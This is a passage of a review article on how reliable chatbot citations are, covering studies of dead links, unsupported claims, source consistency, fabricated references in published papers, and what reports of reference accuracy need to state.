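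Dead links are fairly easy to remove. When GPT-5.1 could check its links with a tool before answering, the share that did not work fell from 16.0% to under 2%. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, used the same tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

A working link can still lead to a page that does not support the claim it is cited for. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports. A program fetched each cited page, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows the results for six of the models.

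| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

Nearly all the links worked, but for half of these models, the cited pages supported fewer than 50% of the claims. On this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse than the versions they replaced, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

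As Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the models lose track of which fact came from which page.

The scoring rules probably exaggerate the problem. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier uncited sentence in that passage, so a page cited for one fact could fail several times for sentences it was never meant to support. If longer searches led to longer passages between citations, this rule would also account for some of the decline, though it is less likely to explain the whole fall to 17%.

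### Whether the same question returns the same sources

Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, collected 60,000 answers from the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026. They sent each of 200 prompts to each engine 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, usually within a few minutes. The source websites for two answers to the same prompt had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.85 for Perplexity, 0.54 for ChatGPT and 0.38 for Gemini.

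Much of Perplexity's lead probably comes from reusing the same search query. It did so for all 50 answers in 298 of its 400 sets, while ChatGPT did so in only 2 sets. Perplexity's score also covers every source it displayed, while the other two scores cover only cited sources. Still, the result fits the study by Ettien and colleagues, in which librarians found Perplexity and OpenEvidence the most consistent tools.

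These overlaps count whole websites, so they make the engines look more consistent than a count of identical pages would. Changing engines alters the references far more. In *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), four engines answered the same ten prompts, and 86.7% of answer pairs from different engines shared no web address.

References can still vary when a chatbot searches a scholarly index. Ai2 Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, searches about 108 million abstracts and 12 million full papers, selects the 50 most relevant passages and writes a report from them. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, asked it ten questions about the study of research on 29 October 2025 and again on 2 November. For a question about evaluating research, 21 of the first report's 22 references appeared again in the second.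 For one about whether open access increases citations, only 13 of 38 did. The Jaccard index, which is the share of all references in either report that appeared in both, was 0.78 for the first question and 0.24 for the second.

In half of the first reports, Asta cited more papers than its search had marked as relevant. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa infer a hidden selection step, but a simpler explanation is that Asta can also cite papers mentioned in the passages it retrieves, as they note in their description of the tool.

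### When a change in sources is justified

Some changes in a chatbot's list of sources are improvements. If a new trial has been published or a journal has retracted a paper since the last search, the list should change.

If new material caused most of the variation, answers from different days would differ more than answers from the same day. Schulte and colleagues measured both, and the table gives the average Jaccard overlap of cited sources across the four engines they tested.

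| Topic | Within 24 hours | From one day to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer electronics | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Property sales | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Sporting goods | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Telecommunications | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The two columns are almost the same, so most of the day-to-day variation would have occurred anyway. The comparison is imperfect because the daily answers came from January to March 2026 and the repeated ones from a few days in late March. But *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), by Sielinski of the vendor IQRush, reached the same conclusion with a different method. Sielinski repeated searches every ten minutes and found that most of the cited pages had not been edited, based on checksums, which are short codes that change whenever a page's content does.

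Real changes in citations build up over several weeks. Chen and Koudas divided 90 days of answers into two-week periods and compared how often ChatGPT cited different pages of the same website. Periods two weeks apart shared 40% of this variation, and periods ten weeks apart shared only 14%. New pages, changes to the search system and changes in the model's queries could all contribute.

The Asta results fall between these cases. Its index is updated weekly, so it could have gained papers between the two dates. But an index rarely loses papers, and the 25 references that disappeared from the report on open access were presumably still in it. Asking each question twice on the same day would have shown how much the reports vary without an update.

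Library databases also change, but someone who saves a PubMed query and its date can rerun it later and see which articles are new. When a paper drops out of a chatbot's answer, the user cannot tell whether the search query changed, the search tool ranked the paper lower, or the search returned the paper but the model did not cite it.

Developers can recover part of this history. In Chen and Koudas's test, OpenAI's API returned the queries and the pages found, while Gemini's returned the queries and the sources it used but no ranked list. Anthropic's API gave Rao and Callison-Burch the sources but not the queries. A complete log can help explain the old answer, but sending the same queries again may bring different results. Pasting them into an ordinary search engine is unlikely to help, because 97% of the pages that ChatGPT had found were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same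 queries.

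## Fabricated references in published papers

Some references that chatbots invent end up in published papers. Counting them there shows how often authors, reviewers and editors miss false references, which tests of chatbots can't measure. The two largest counts, both from May 2026, have very different totals.

The smaller total comes from an audit in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, some of whom later ran the test of 26 models. They checked papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes the method. A program looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record it found with the reference. If the two differed in more than formatting, the program searched four indexes for the title and counted the reference as fabricated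 if none of them had it.

Of 97.1 million references, 4,046 were fabricated, spread across 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose tenfold, from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Many news reports gave a twelvefold rise, which must be the rise in fabricated references rather than in papers containing them. There were about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023, 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026.

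*LLM hallucinations in the wild* covers 111 million references from PubMed Central and three archives of preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review. For each month t, the researchers estimated the number of hallucinated references as

Nₜ = Rₜ × εₜ,

where R is the number of references and ε is the increase since November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, in the share whose titles match no known work. If 0.1% had no match then and 0.3% have none now, the method counts 0.2% of all references as hallucinated, or two thirds of the unmatched ones. The table shows the estimates for August 2025.

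| Archive | Main fields | Share hallucinated | Number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 0.27% | 8,140 |
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| SSRN | Social science, law | 1.91% | 767 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |

The 2025 total of 146,932 is partly a projection. The data end in August, and the researchers extended each archive's growth curve to December.

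### Why the totals differ

The preprint archives explain only a small part of the gap, because PubMed Central accounts for 64% of the August estimate. Even for PubMed Central alone, the other study's rate is about 20 times the *Lancet* audit's. At the end of 2025, the audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is 0.013% of references, compared with 0.27% in the other study.

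The main reason is probably that the *Lancet* audit could detect a fabrication only if the reference had an identifier that led to some other paper. It left out the 23% of references that had no suitable identifier. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so fabrications should be more common in that group. If the group explained the whole gap, about 1.1% of its references would be fabricated, which is plausible. A commenter on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* pointed to a 2025 materials science article with nine apparently invented references whose DOIs lead nowhere. The audit's method would have missed them even if the journal had been in PubMed Central.

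The *Lancet* team estimated that 91% of the references it flagged were fabricated. *Practical Neurology* notes that the team did not estimate how many it missed, so the count of 4,046 is best read as a minimum.

The larger estimate could be too high or too low. It would be too high if something else has made real references harder to match since 2022, such as more citations of works that no index covers. As a check, students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each archive, and the share they judged fabricated was broadly in line with the estimate. The estimate could be too low because the program compared only titles, so it accepted references with real titles and invented authors.

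### Conference papers

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu and colleagues audited 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. They checked every flagged reference by hand and found 603 that they could not trace to any work and about 136 that cited a real work with the wrong title or other errors. In total, 604 papers (1.07%) contained at least one such reference.

The share of affected papers was between 0.76% and 0.98% each year from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. At the earlier average of 0.89%, about 130 of the 14,607 papers from 2025 would have been affected, but about 235 were. More than half of the affected papers in 2025 could therefore reflect the kind of mistakes researchers already made before chatbots were common.

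To see whether the program had missed any, Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the references it had accepted and found no errors. That sample is too small to rule out many misses, since up to about 0.75% of the accepted references, or some 16,000, could still be wrong.

Other audits of the same conferences disagree about how common the problem is. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 fabricated references in 53 papers, about 1% of those at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports that about 5% of that year's NeurIPS papers had at least two likely hallucinated references. Its count also includes real titles with substantially wrong author lists, which a title search would not catch. This could explain much of the difference, since models often invent coauthors for real papers.

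False alarms could also explain some of it. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested RefChecker, the program that Russinovich and colleagues built, on 104 references from three documents. It caught 32 of the 33 faulty references but flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. The conference audit searched the web again for doubtful cases, so its error rate may be much lower.

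*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows that an automatic audit can greatly overestimate the number of fabricated references. In January, İlter reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models led to no existing work. The audit had taken the references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text had damaged many identifiers. In November, İlter repeated the audit using the papers' source files and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 939 references behind the original figure was among the 13. Nine of the 13 combined parts of real publications, and two had the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted.

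The recent increase also appears in audits that checked suspicious references by hand. In computing education research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed that 30 of 464 suspicious references were hallucinated, all in papers from 2025 and 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with hallucinated references at three language technology conferences. The share of affected papers rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*.

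### How false references reach print

An audit of papers can't identify which model wrote a reference, as Topaz and colleagues say of their own work in *The Lancet*. It also can't show whether models are getting better or worse. The number of fabricated references in print depends on how many references authors take from chatbots, what share of those are false, and what share of the false ones authors miss. If authors took four times as many references from chatbots, the fabrication rate halved, and authors caught the same share of false references, twice as many would reach print. The rise since 2023 is therefore compatible with some newer models fabricating references less often.

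A false reference also doesn't prove that a chatbot was involved. The *Lancet* team lists other possible causes, including deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. In one surgical journal, 11 papers from 2025 had the same two core coauthors and a total of 15 fabricated references on subjects such as gene editing and nanovaccines. A paper mill can also use a chatbot, so these causes overlap.

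The evidence for chatbots as a major cause is statistical. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found more hallucinated references in arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing (r = 0.44), and the same pattern in individual papers. Most of the growth came from papers with only a few unmatched references. The researchers suggest that authors accept a mixture of real and false references from a chatbot without checking them all.

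Little is known about how many false references people catch before publication, because nobody sees the ones that authors delete from their drafts. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* covers two later stages. It used 30,981 submissions that arXiv had rejected to estimate that 78.8% of hallucinated references pass the site's moderation, which does not routinely check reference lists. It also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. Journals may stop more false references than this figure suggests, because the sample excluded preprints that never appeared in a journal.

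In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers and got 94 usable replies. Of these respondents, 41.5% said they copy reference entries without checking them. Among the 75 who used AI tools, 13 said they cite papers that AI suggests without reading them. Of 30 reviewers, 23 did not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a false one. Xu and colleagues recruited people through social media and 300 emails, so those who replied may have been unusually interested in the problem. They also write in their discussion that participants who used AI inserted more invalid references, but a questionnaire about habits could not have measured that.

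### Whether the same false references recur

Models could learn fabricated references from published papers and repeat them. Topaz and colleagues' test of 26 models included 50 passages that had been published with a fabricated reference. When the models had to supply a reference in the same place, the titles they gave had an average similarity of 0.34 to the fabricated one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases. A similarity of 0.34 is low, because even unrelated titles score above 0 if they share words or strings of letters.

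The models therefore usually gave something else, even with the same surrounding text. This fits the finding that fabricated references recur less often than real ones in repeated runs. But the average may include a few exact repeats, and the older models finished training before many of these fabrications appeared. The result doesn't show what models will do after training on papers from 2025 and 2026.

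Chatbots repeat some false references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes a 2023 case in which ChatGPT invented five medical papers and, when asked again, gave the same titles with different years and identifiers. If the second request was in the same conversation, ChatGPT may have copied the titles from its first answer.

A better-known case is "Education Governance and Datafication", a nonexistent paper attributed to Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva. Digital Humanities Now's *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026) recounts how Williamson used Google Scholar to trace the growing number of papers that cite it. People may have copied the reference from each other, or chatbots may have invented it more than once. Dirk Spennemann's analysis, summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated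 citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, supports the second explanation. He argues that such references are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords.

Copying can spread an error widely even when no chatbot is involved. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for "AugMix", a real 2020 paper on image recognition, in 16 conference papers. They traced it to a likely source, the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. That button produces the wrong title. In their survey, 72.6% of respondents usually took references from the similar button in Google Scholar, so a mistake in such a service could reach many papers.

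Copying also makes fabrications harder to count. According to its supplement, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* treats a title as real if it appears in at least three Google Scholar records, to avoid flagging real but obscure works. Its estimate therefore excludes the most widely copied fabrications.

### Penalties and screening

Researchers who use hallucinated references now face a ban from arXiv, according to a 2026 news report in *Nature* that Badalova and Mayr cite. ICLR, a large AI conference, hired the detection company GPTZero to check submissions for fabricated references, Fortune reported in January 2026. The organisers of ACL 2026, a conference on language technology, found references to non-existent works in the final versions of more than 100 accepted papers and issued a statement on rejecting such papers without further review.

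Publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers when the *Lancet* team checked in February 2026. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends manuscripts with doubtful references back to their authors, and usually rejects a manuscript if more than a small proportion of its references are doubtful. PLOS said it was exploring screening across all its journals, and that it does not automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct because misconduct requires intent.

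Editors and researchers disagree about when to retract published papers that contain fabricated references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue that a paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted because its authors are responsible for all of it. Topaz would retract a paper only if the false references are central to its conclusions, and prefers a correction if there are one or two incidental ones. Most of the affected papers in the audit would avoid retraction under his approach, since 91% had only one or two false references.

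Automatic screening can't yet settle these cases without human review. Of the five programs that Badalova and Mayr tested, HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, but it still flagged 20 of 71 good references and missed 15 of 33 faulty ones. If 0.27% of references are fabricated, 10,000 references would include 27 fabrications. At the tested error rates, the program would catch about 15 of them and wrongly flag about 2,800 real references. The test used only three documents, too few to establish the program's usual error rate, but even a false-alarm rate of 1% would leave an editor about 100 real references to clear among those 10,000.

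## What a claim about reference reliability has to state

The same model can have very different fabrication rates in different studies. DeepSeek-V3.1 fabricated 14.2% of its references when Xu and colleagues tested it, but 28.9% in Naser's audit. Llama 4 Maverick's rate was lower in Naser's audit, at 33.5% compared with 45.8%, so stricter checking by Naser can't explain both differences. The audits also differed in their subjects, tasks and matching rules. Without these conditions, a claim such as "DeepSeek fabricates 14% of its references" is little help in predicting the rate on another task.

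### Matching rules and indexes

The matching rule alone can change a rate by more than half. The table shows the share of references without a match at Naser's main cutoff of 80 points and at his lenient cutoff of 65, next to the rates from Xu and colleagues.

| Model | Naser, cutoff 80 | Naser, cutoff 65 | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% | 14.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% | 45.8% |
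| GPT-4o mini | 45.3% | 16.7% | Not tested |

DeepSeek-V3.1's rates in the last two columns are almost identical, but this is probably a coincidence rather than independent confirmation, since Maverick's rates in the same columns are 34 points apart. Maverick also ranks ahead of DeepSeek-V3.1 at the lenient cutoff. Naser writes that the best three and worst two models are the same at both cutoffs, but his table shows GPT-5 nano falling from second place to fifth and Llama 4 Scout rising from ninth to sixth.

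His validation sample suggests that the lower cutoff comes closer to the true rate of invented papers. GPT-4o mini had 2,237 references between the two cutoffs and 1,305 below both. In the sample, which mixed all ten models, a web search failed to confirm 4 of 75 references between the cutoffs and 67 of 75 below them. If GPT-4o mini's references were typical, about 1,285 of its 7,824 were invented, or 16%. The higher cutoff's 45.3% is much too high as a rate of invented papers, although many of the references between the cutoffs probably contain errors that a reader would have to correct.

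The choice of index can matter even more. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) asked four models 100 questions about Ukrainian law and checked the statute articles they cited against a database built from court decisions. With the May 2026 version of the database, 15% to 21% of the citations appeared to be invented. Ten weeks later, an update had expanded its coverage of Ukraine's legal codes from 21,736 to 27,601 articles and added many provisions from other laws. With the updated database, 0.1% to 1.1% of the citations in the same answers appeared to be invented, and Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from first place to third.

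All 54 citations that the earlier version flagged were to real articles. The later version flagged only four. Two gave article numbers higher than the last article in their code, one was to a real article that no decision in the database cited, and Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, which may have been to a repealed provision. The differences between the models were too small to distinguish from chance with either version. Nobody can repeat the earlier check, because the update overwrote the old database.

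A failed lookup can also make a real reference look fabricated. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI agents on biomedical research questions and checked the identifiers they cited. At first, the checking program counted a record as missing whenever a database refused a lookup because of too many requests, which inflated the fabrication rate more than tenfold. A recheck found that about 35 of 4,863 identifiers, or 0.7%, were fabricated.

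### Scores from other tasks

A low hallucination score on another task is weak evidence of how reliable a chatbot's references are. Ettien and colleagues point out that GPT-4o mini, which most of their ChatGPT users had, scored 1.7% on a public hallucination leaderboard run by the company Vectara. Yet 81% of the distinct references that ChatGPT gave the librarians were fabricated.

The two figures measure different tasks, so they don't conflict. For the leaderboard, a model summarises a document supplied in the prompt, and the score is the share of summaries that add something the document does not support. A model can do well by staying close to the text. The librarians supplied no documents, so ChatGPT had to produce the authors, titles and journals itself.

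The leaderboard's temperature of 0 probably explains little of the gap, although Ettien and colleagues suggest that it helps explain it. A model that has not learned a title will still write a false one at temperature 0.

### What counts as one reference

Even a single answer can have several accuracy scores. In March 2026, two orthopaedic surgeons asked ChatGPT-5.3 how to manage open fractures, in which a wound exposes the broken bone. The answer covered 15 topics, and the surgeons asked for three PubMed-indexed references for each. *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management* (Kutluay and Kondil, 2026) reports all of the following scores for those 45 references.

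| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Reference matches a real article, with or without errors | 30 of 45 (66.7%) |
| Every detail correct | 11 of 45 (24.4%) |
| Every detail correct, counting each source once | 4 of 36 (11.1%) |
| Points for accuracy, with half credit for references with errors | 41 of 90 (45.6%) |
| Points for accuracy and relevance combined | 71 of 135 (52.6%) |

Eight of the 11 fully correct references were the same review article, which ChatGPT cited under eight different topics. Someone who wanted a bibliography would therefore get only four different works that needed no correction.

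Repetition alone didn't show that a source was real. ChatGPT also gave two other sources twice each, and the published scores imply that the surgeons could not verify either. Both may still be real, because the study counted books and guidelines as unverifiable. For the same reason, the 15 references without a match don't establish a fabrication rate of 33%.

Kutluay and Kondil suggest that requiring three references for every topic encouraged repeated and invented references. ChatGPT had web search available, but its output did not show whether it had searched, so we can't tell whether the result reflects free recall or search.

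### From a rate to a reading list

A fabrication rate that sounds low can still affect most reading lists. If 5% of a model's references are fabricated, each independently of the others, the chance that a list of 30 contains at least one is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79, or 79%.

To bring that chance below 5%, the model would have to fabricate fewer than 0.17% of its references.

Fabricated references often cluster, because a model may be more accurate on some topics than on others. In the test by Seifi and Seyfi, Grok-4 fabricated none of its ten references on one topic and nine of ten on each of two others. Statisticians measure this clustering with a within-reply correlation, which is 0 if fabrications occur independently within a reply and 1 if each reply's references are either all real or all fabricated. The published counts imply a correlation of about 0.34 for Grok-4, 0.21 for GPT-5.3 and close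 to 0 for DeepSeek-V3.

When fabrications cluster, fewer lists contain any, but those lists contain more of them. The beta-binomial distribution, a standard way to model this, gives each reply its own fabrication rate. With an average rate of 5% and a within-reply correlation of 0.3, the chance that a list of 30 references contains a fabrication is about 28%, compared with 79% if fabrications were independent. The average is still 1.5 per list, so each affected list has about five. Readers can't tell these situations apart from the share of fabricated references alone, so a study should also give the share of replies that contain at least one fabrication.

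Clustering also makes a large sample less informative than it looks. If a study collects n references in replies of m each, with a within-reply correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent references. For 1,000 references in replies of ten with a correlation of 0.3, that is 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 270. The margin of error around a fabrication rate of 30% would grow from 2.8 percentage points to 5.5.

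Allowing for clustering among references can change a study's conclusion. Grok-4 fabricated 50 of 100 references and GPT-5.3 fabricated 27. If the references were independent, two equally accurate models would differ by that much or more about 0.1% of the time. Seifi and Seyfi allowed for clustering and got 6.9%, so they did not treat the difference as established.

The large audits handle this differently. Topaz and colleagues collected 24,518 replies, but their confidence interval for the overall fabrication rate allows for clustering by passage, so it is about as wide as one from 360 independent replies. Adding passages would have narrowed it more than adding replies to the same passages. Naser's interval for GPT-5 mini, from 10.4% to 12.5%, is about as wide as one from 3,555 independent references. But the references came from repeated prompts on 101 topics, so the true uncertainty is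 probably larger.

### Publication dates, versions and single runs

Studies of chatbots are often out of date when they appear. Ettien and colleagues collected their data in August and September 2024 and published in October 2026. Seifi and Seyfi tested GPT-5.3 in March 2026 and published in August. Kutluay and Kondil also tested it in March and published in September. In May, before either paper appeared, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw a GPT-5.3 chat snapshot. Topaz and colleagues were faster, and their September paper included tests from July.

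An old result can still be a sound record of what a model did, and Ettien and colleagues present theirs as a baseline for later tests. But it supports only a dated claim in the past tense, such as "ChatGPT fabricated most of its references in a test in 2024". Readers can't assume that the current version is better, because newer versions have sometimes given more false references than older ones.

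A study should also state whether it tested a fixed model snapshot or a public website that the company can change at any time. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* limits its findings to what the public websites returned during a stated period, and warns against reading them as permanent rankings of the underlying models. This narrower claim may be more useful to people who use the same websites.

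A single answer can't show whether others would resemble it. Kutluay and Kondil call the one answer they analysed "representative", though they also say that their rates describe only that output. Seifi and Seyfi asked about each topic once, so their results can't show whether Grok-4 usually gives good references on skull pressure or happened to produce a good list that day. They say nobody can reproduce the exact references and call this an accepted limitation of research on language models. That is reasonable for the individual references, but several runs per topic would have shown how much the error rate varied.

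### What a sound report includes

Rao and Callison-Burch note that earlier studies are hard to compare because they request references in different ways, check from three to more than seven fields, and define hallucination differently. The table lists what a report needs to state and gives an example of how much each item can matter.

| Item | What to state | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Exact model name, website or API, days of testing | GPT-5.2 fabricated 36.4%, GPT-5.5 14.5% | Topaz and colleagues |
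| Search | Whether it was off, available or actually used | GPT-5: 42.5% invalid without search, 59.0% with it | Xu and colleagues |
| Prompt | Full wording, including any required number or years | 55.0% unmatched for important papers, 74.1% for recent advances | Naser |
| Runs | Number of topics and runs per topic | 72% of guidelines correct in one session, but no chatbot averaged over 58.7% | Pastucha and colleagues |
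| Denominator | Replies, all references or distinct references | Copilot: 42% of all references fabricated, 73% of distinct ones | Ettien and colleagues |
| Refusals | How many, and whether the rate includes them | Claude Opus 4.8: 10.2% of requests, 21.3% of answers | Topaz and colleagues |
| Matching | Fields, cutoff, indexes and date of the check | GPT-4o mini: 45.3% or 16.7% unmatched | Naser |
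| Overlap | Share of references that recur between runs | Ai2 Asta: 0.78 on one question, 0.24 on another | Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa |

A short statement can cover most of these items. On March 10, 2026, GPT-5.3 fabricated 27 of 100 references on ten topics in neurocritical care. Seifi and Seyfi used the paid web version with search off and required exactly ten references per topic, all from 2020 or later. Two specialists checked each reference in PubMed, Crossref and Google Scholar and tested its DOI. The only item missing is the overlap between runs, because Seifi and Seyfi asked about each topic just once.

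A claim also has to define labels such as "hallucination". Seifi and Seyfi report a "hallucination rate" of 69% for GPT-5.3 because they count any inaccuracy, including a typo in an author's name. A journalist could accurately quote either 27% or 69% from the same test.

Reporting guidelines for chatbot studies already include many of these details. One of them, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), covers studies of health advice. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a study of advice on vegetarian and vegan diets, followed CHART and reports the model names, the means of access, the dates and location of the queries, the source of the prompts, the standard for judging answers, and how the researchers chose the sample size. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* adds that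 CHART emphasizes keeping a record of the responses. With that record, others can check the references even if the chatbot no longer gives the same ones.

CHART leaves some gaps for studies of references. Its requirement to describe the standard for judging answers should cover the index and the matching cutoff, but researchers could name PubMed and Google Scholar without giving a cutoff. The items the diet study lists do not include the overlap between runs or whether a repeated reference counts once or several times. These details matter less for advice, which experts usually grade one answer at a time.

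Researchers also often leave out what the guidelines request. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models* cites a systematic review that found wide differences in how studies of health chatbots reported versions, dates, settings and prompts. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for medical research on language models, to studies of kidney medicine. Many of these studies omitted details of the prompts or the model's setup, and few described steps to make their results reproducible.

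Older checklists for medical AI are not an adequate substitute. They do not fully allow for models that can give different outputs for identical input, according to *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, which examines radiology research.

### Whether the same references need to come back

Someone who needs a few good papers may not care whether the chatbot would give the same ones tomorrow. If every reference is real and relevant, each list is useful, and asking again may turn up more. Ettien and colleagues accept this variation for limited needs, such as a student's assignment, provided that the tool rarely fabricates references.

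The argument is weaker when people use the list to judge what the research as a whole has found. Suppose there are 40 sound trials of a treatment, 20 with favourable results and 20 with unfavourable ones, and a chatbot returns five at random. At least four of the five would point the same way for 34% of users. These users would see evidence that looks clearly one-sided, some in favour of the treatment and others against it, even though every reference was real and relevant. Ettien and colleagues raise the same concern about people who ask the same question and see different papers.

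Repeatability would not solve this problem, because a chatbot could give everyone the same one-sided list. Users also need some idea of how much literature the list leaves out. The number of references is little help, because the chatbots in the librarians' study averaged about five per reply, with little variation between topics. But the simple PubMed searches returned 36 articles on one topic and 98 on the other.

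A systematic review has stricter requirements. Reviewers try to find every study that bears on a question, and other researchers must be able to rerun, check and update the search. Ettien and colleagues therefore consider the chatbots they tested unsuitable replacements for databases in such reviews.

Database searches don't always meet this standard either. Ettien and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Melissa Rethlefsen and others, which found that the search strategies in systematic reviews were poorly reported and not reproducible. Review teams can fix this by publishing their exact query and its date, but publishing a chatbot prompt would not have the same effect.

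A repeatable search can still miss relevant work. The two PubMed searches found 31 relevant articles that none of the chatbots gave, but Claude gave 21 relevant works that neither PubMed nor any other chatbot returned. Ettien and colleagues suggest using chatbots to think of search terms and a database to run the search. Other researchers can then repeat the search from the published query, even if the chatbot would suggest different terms next time.
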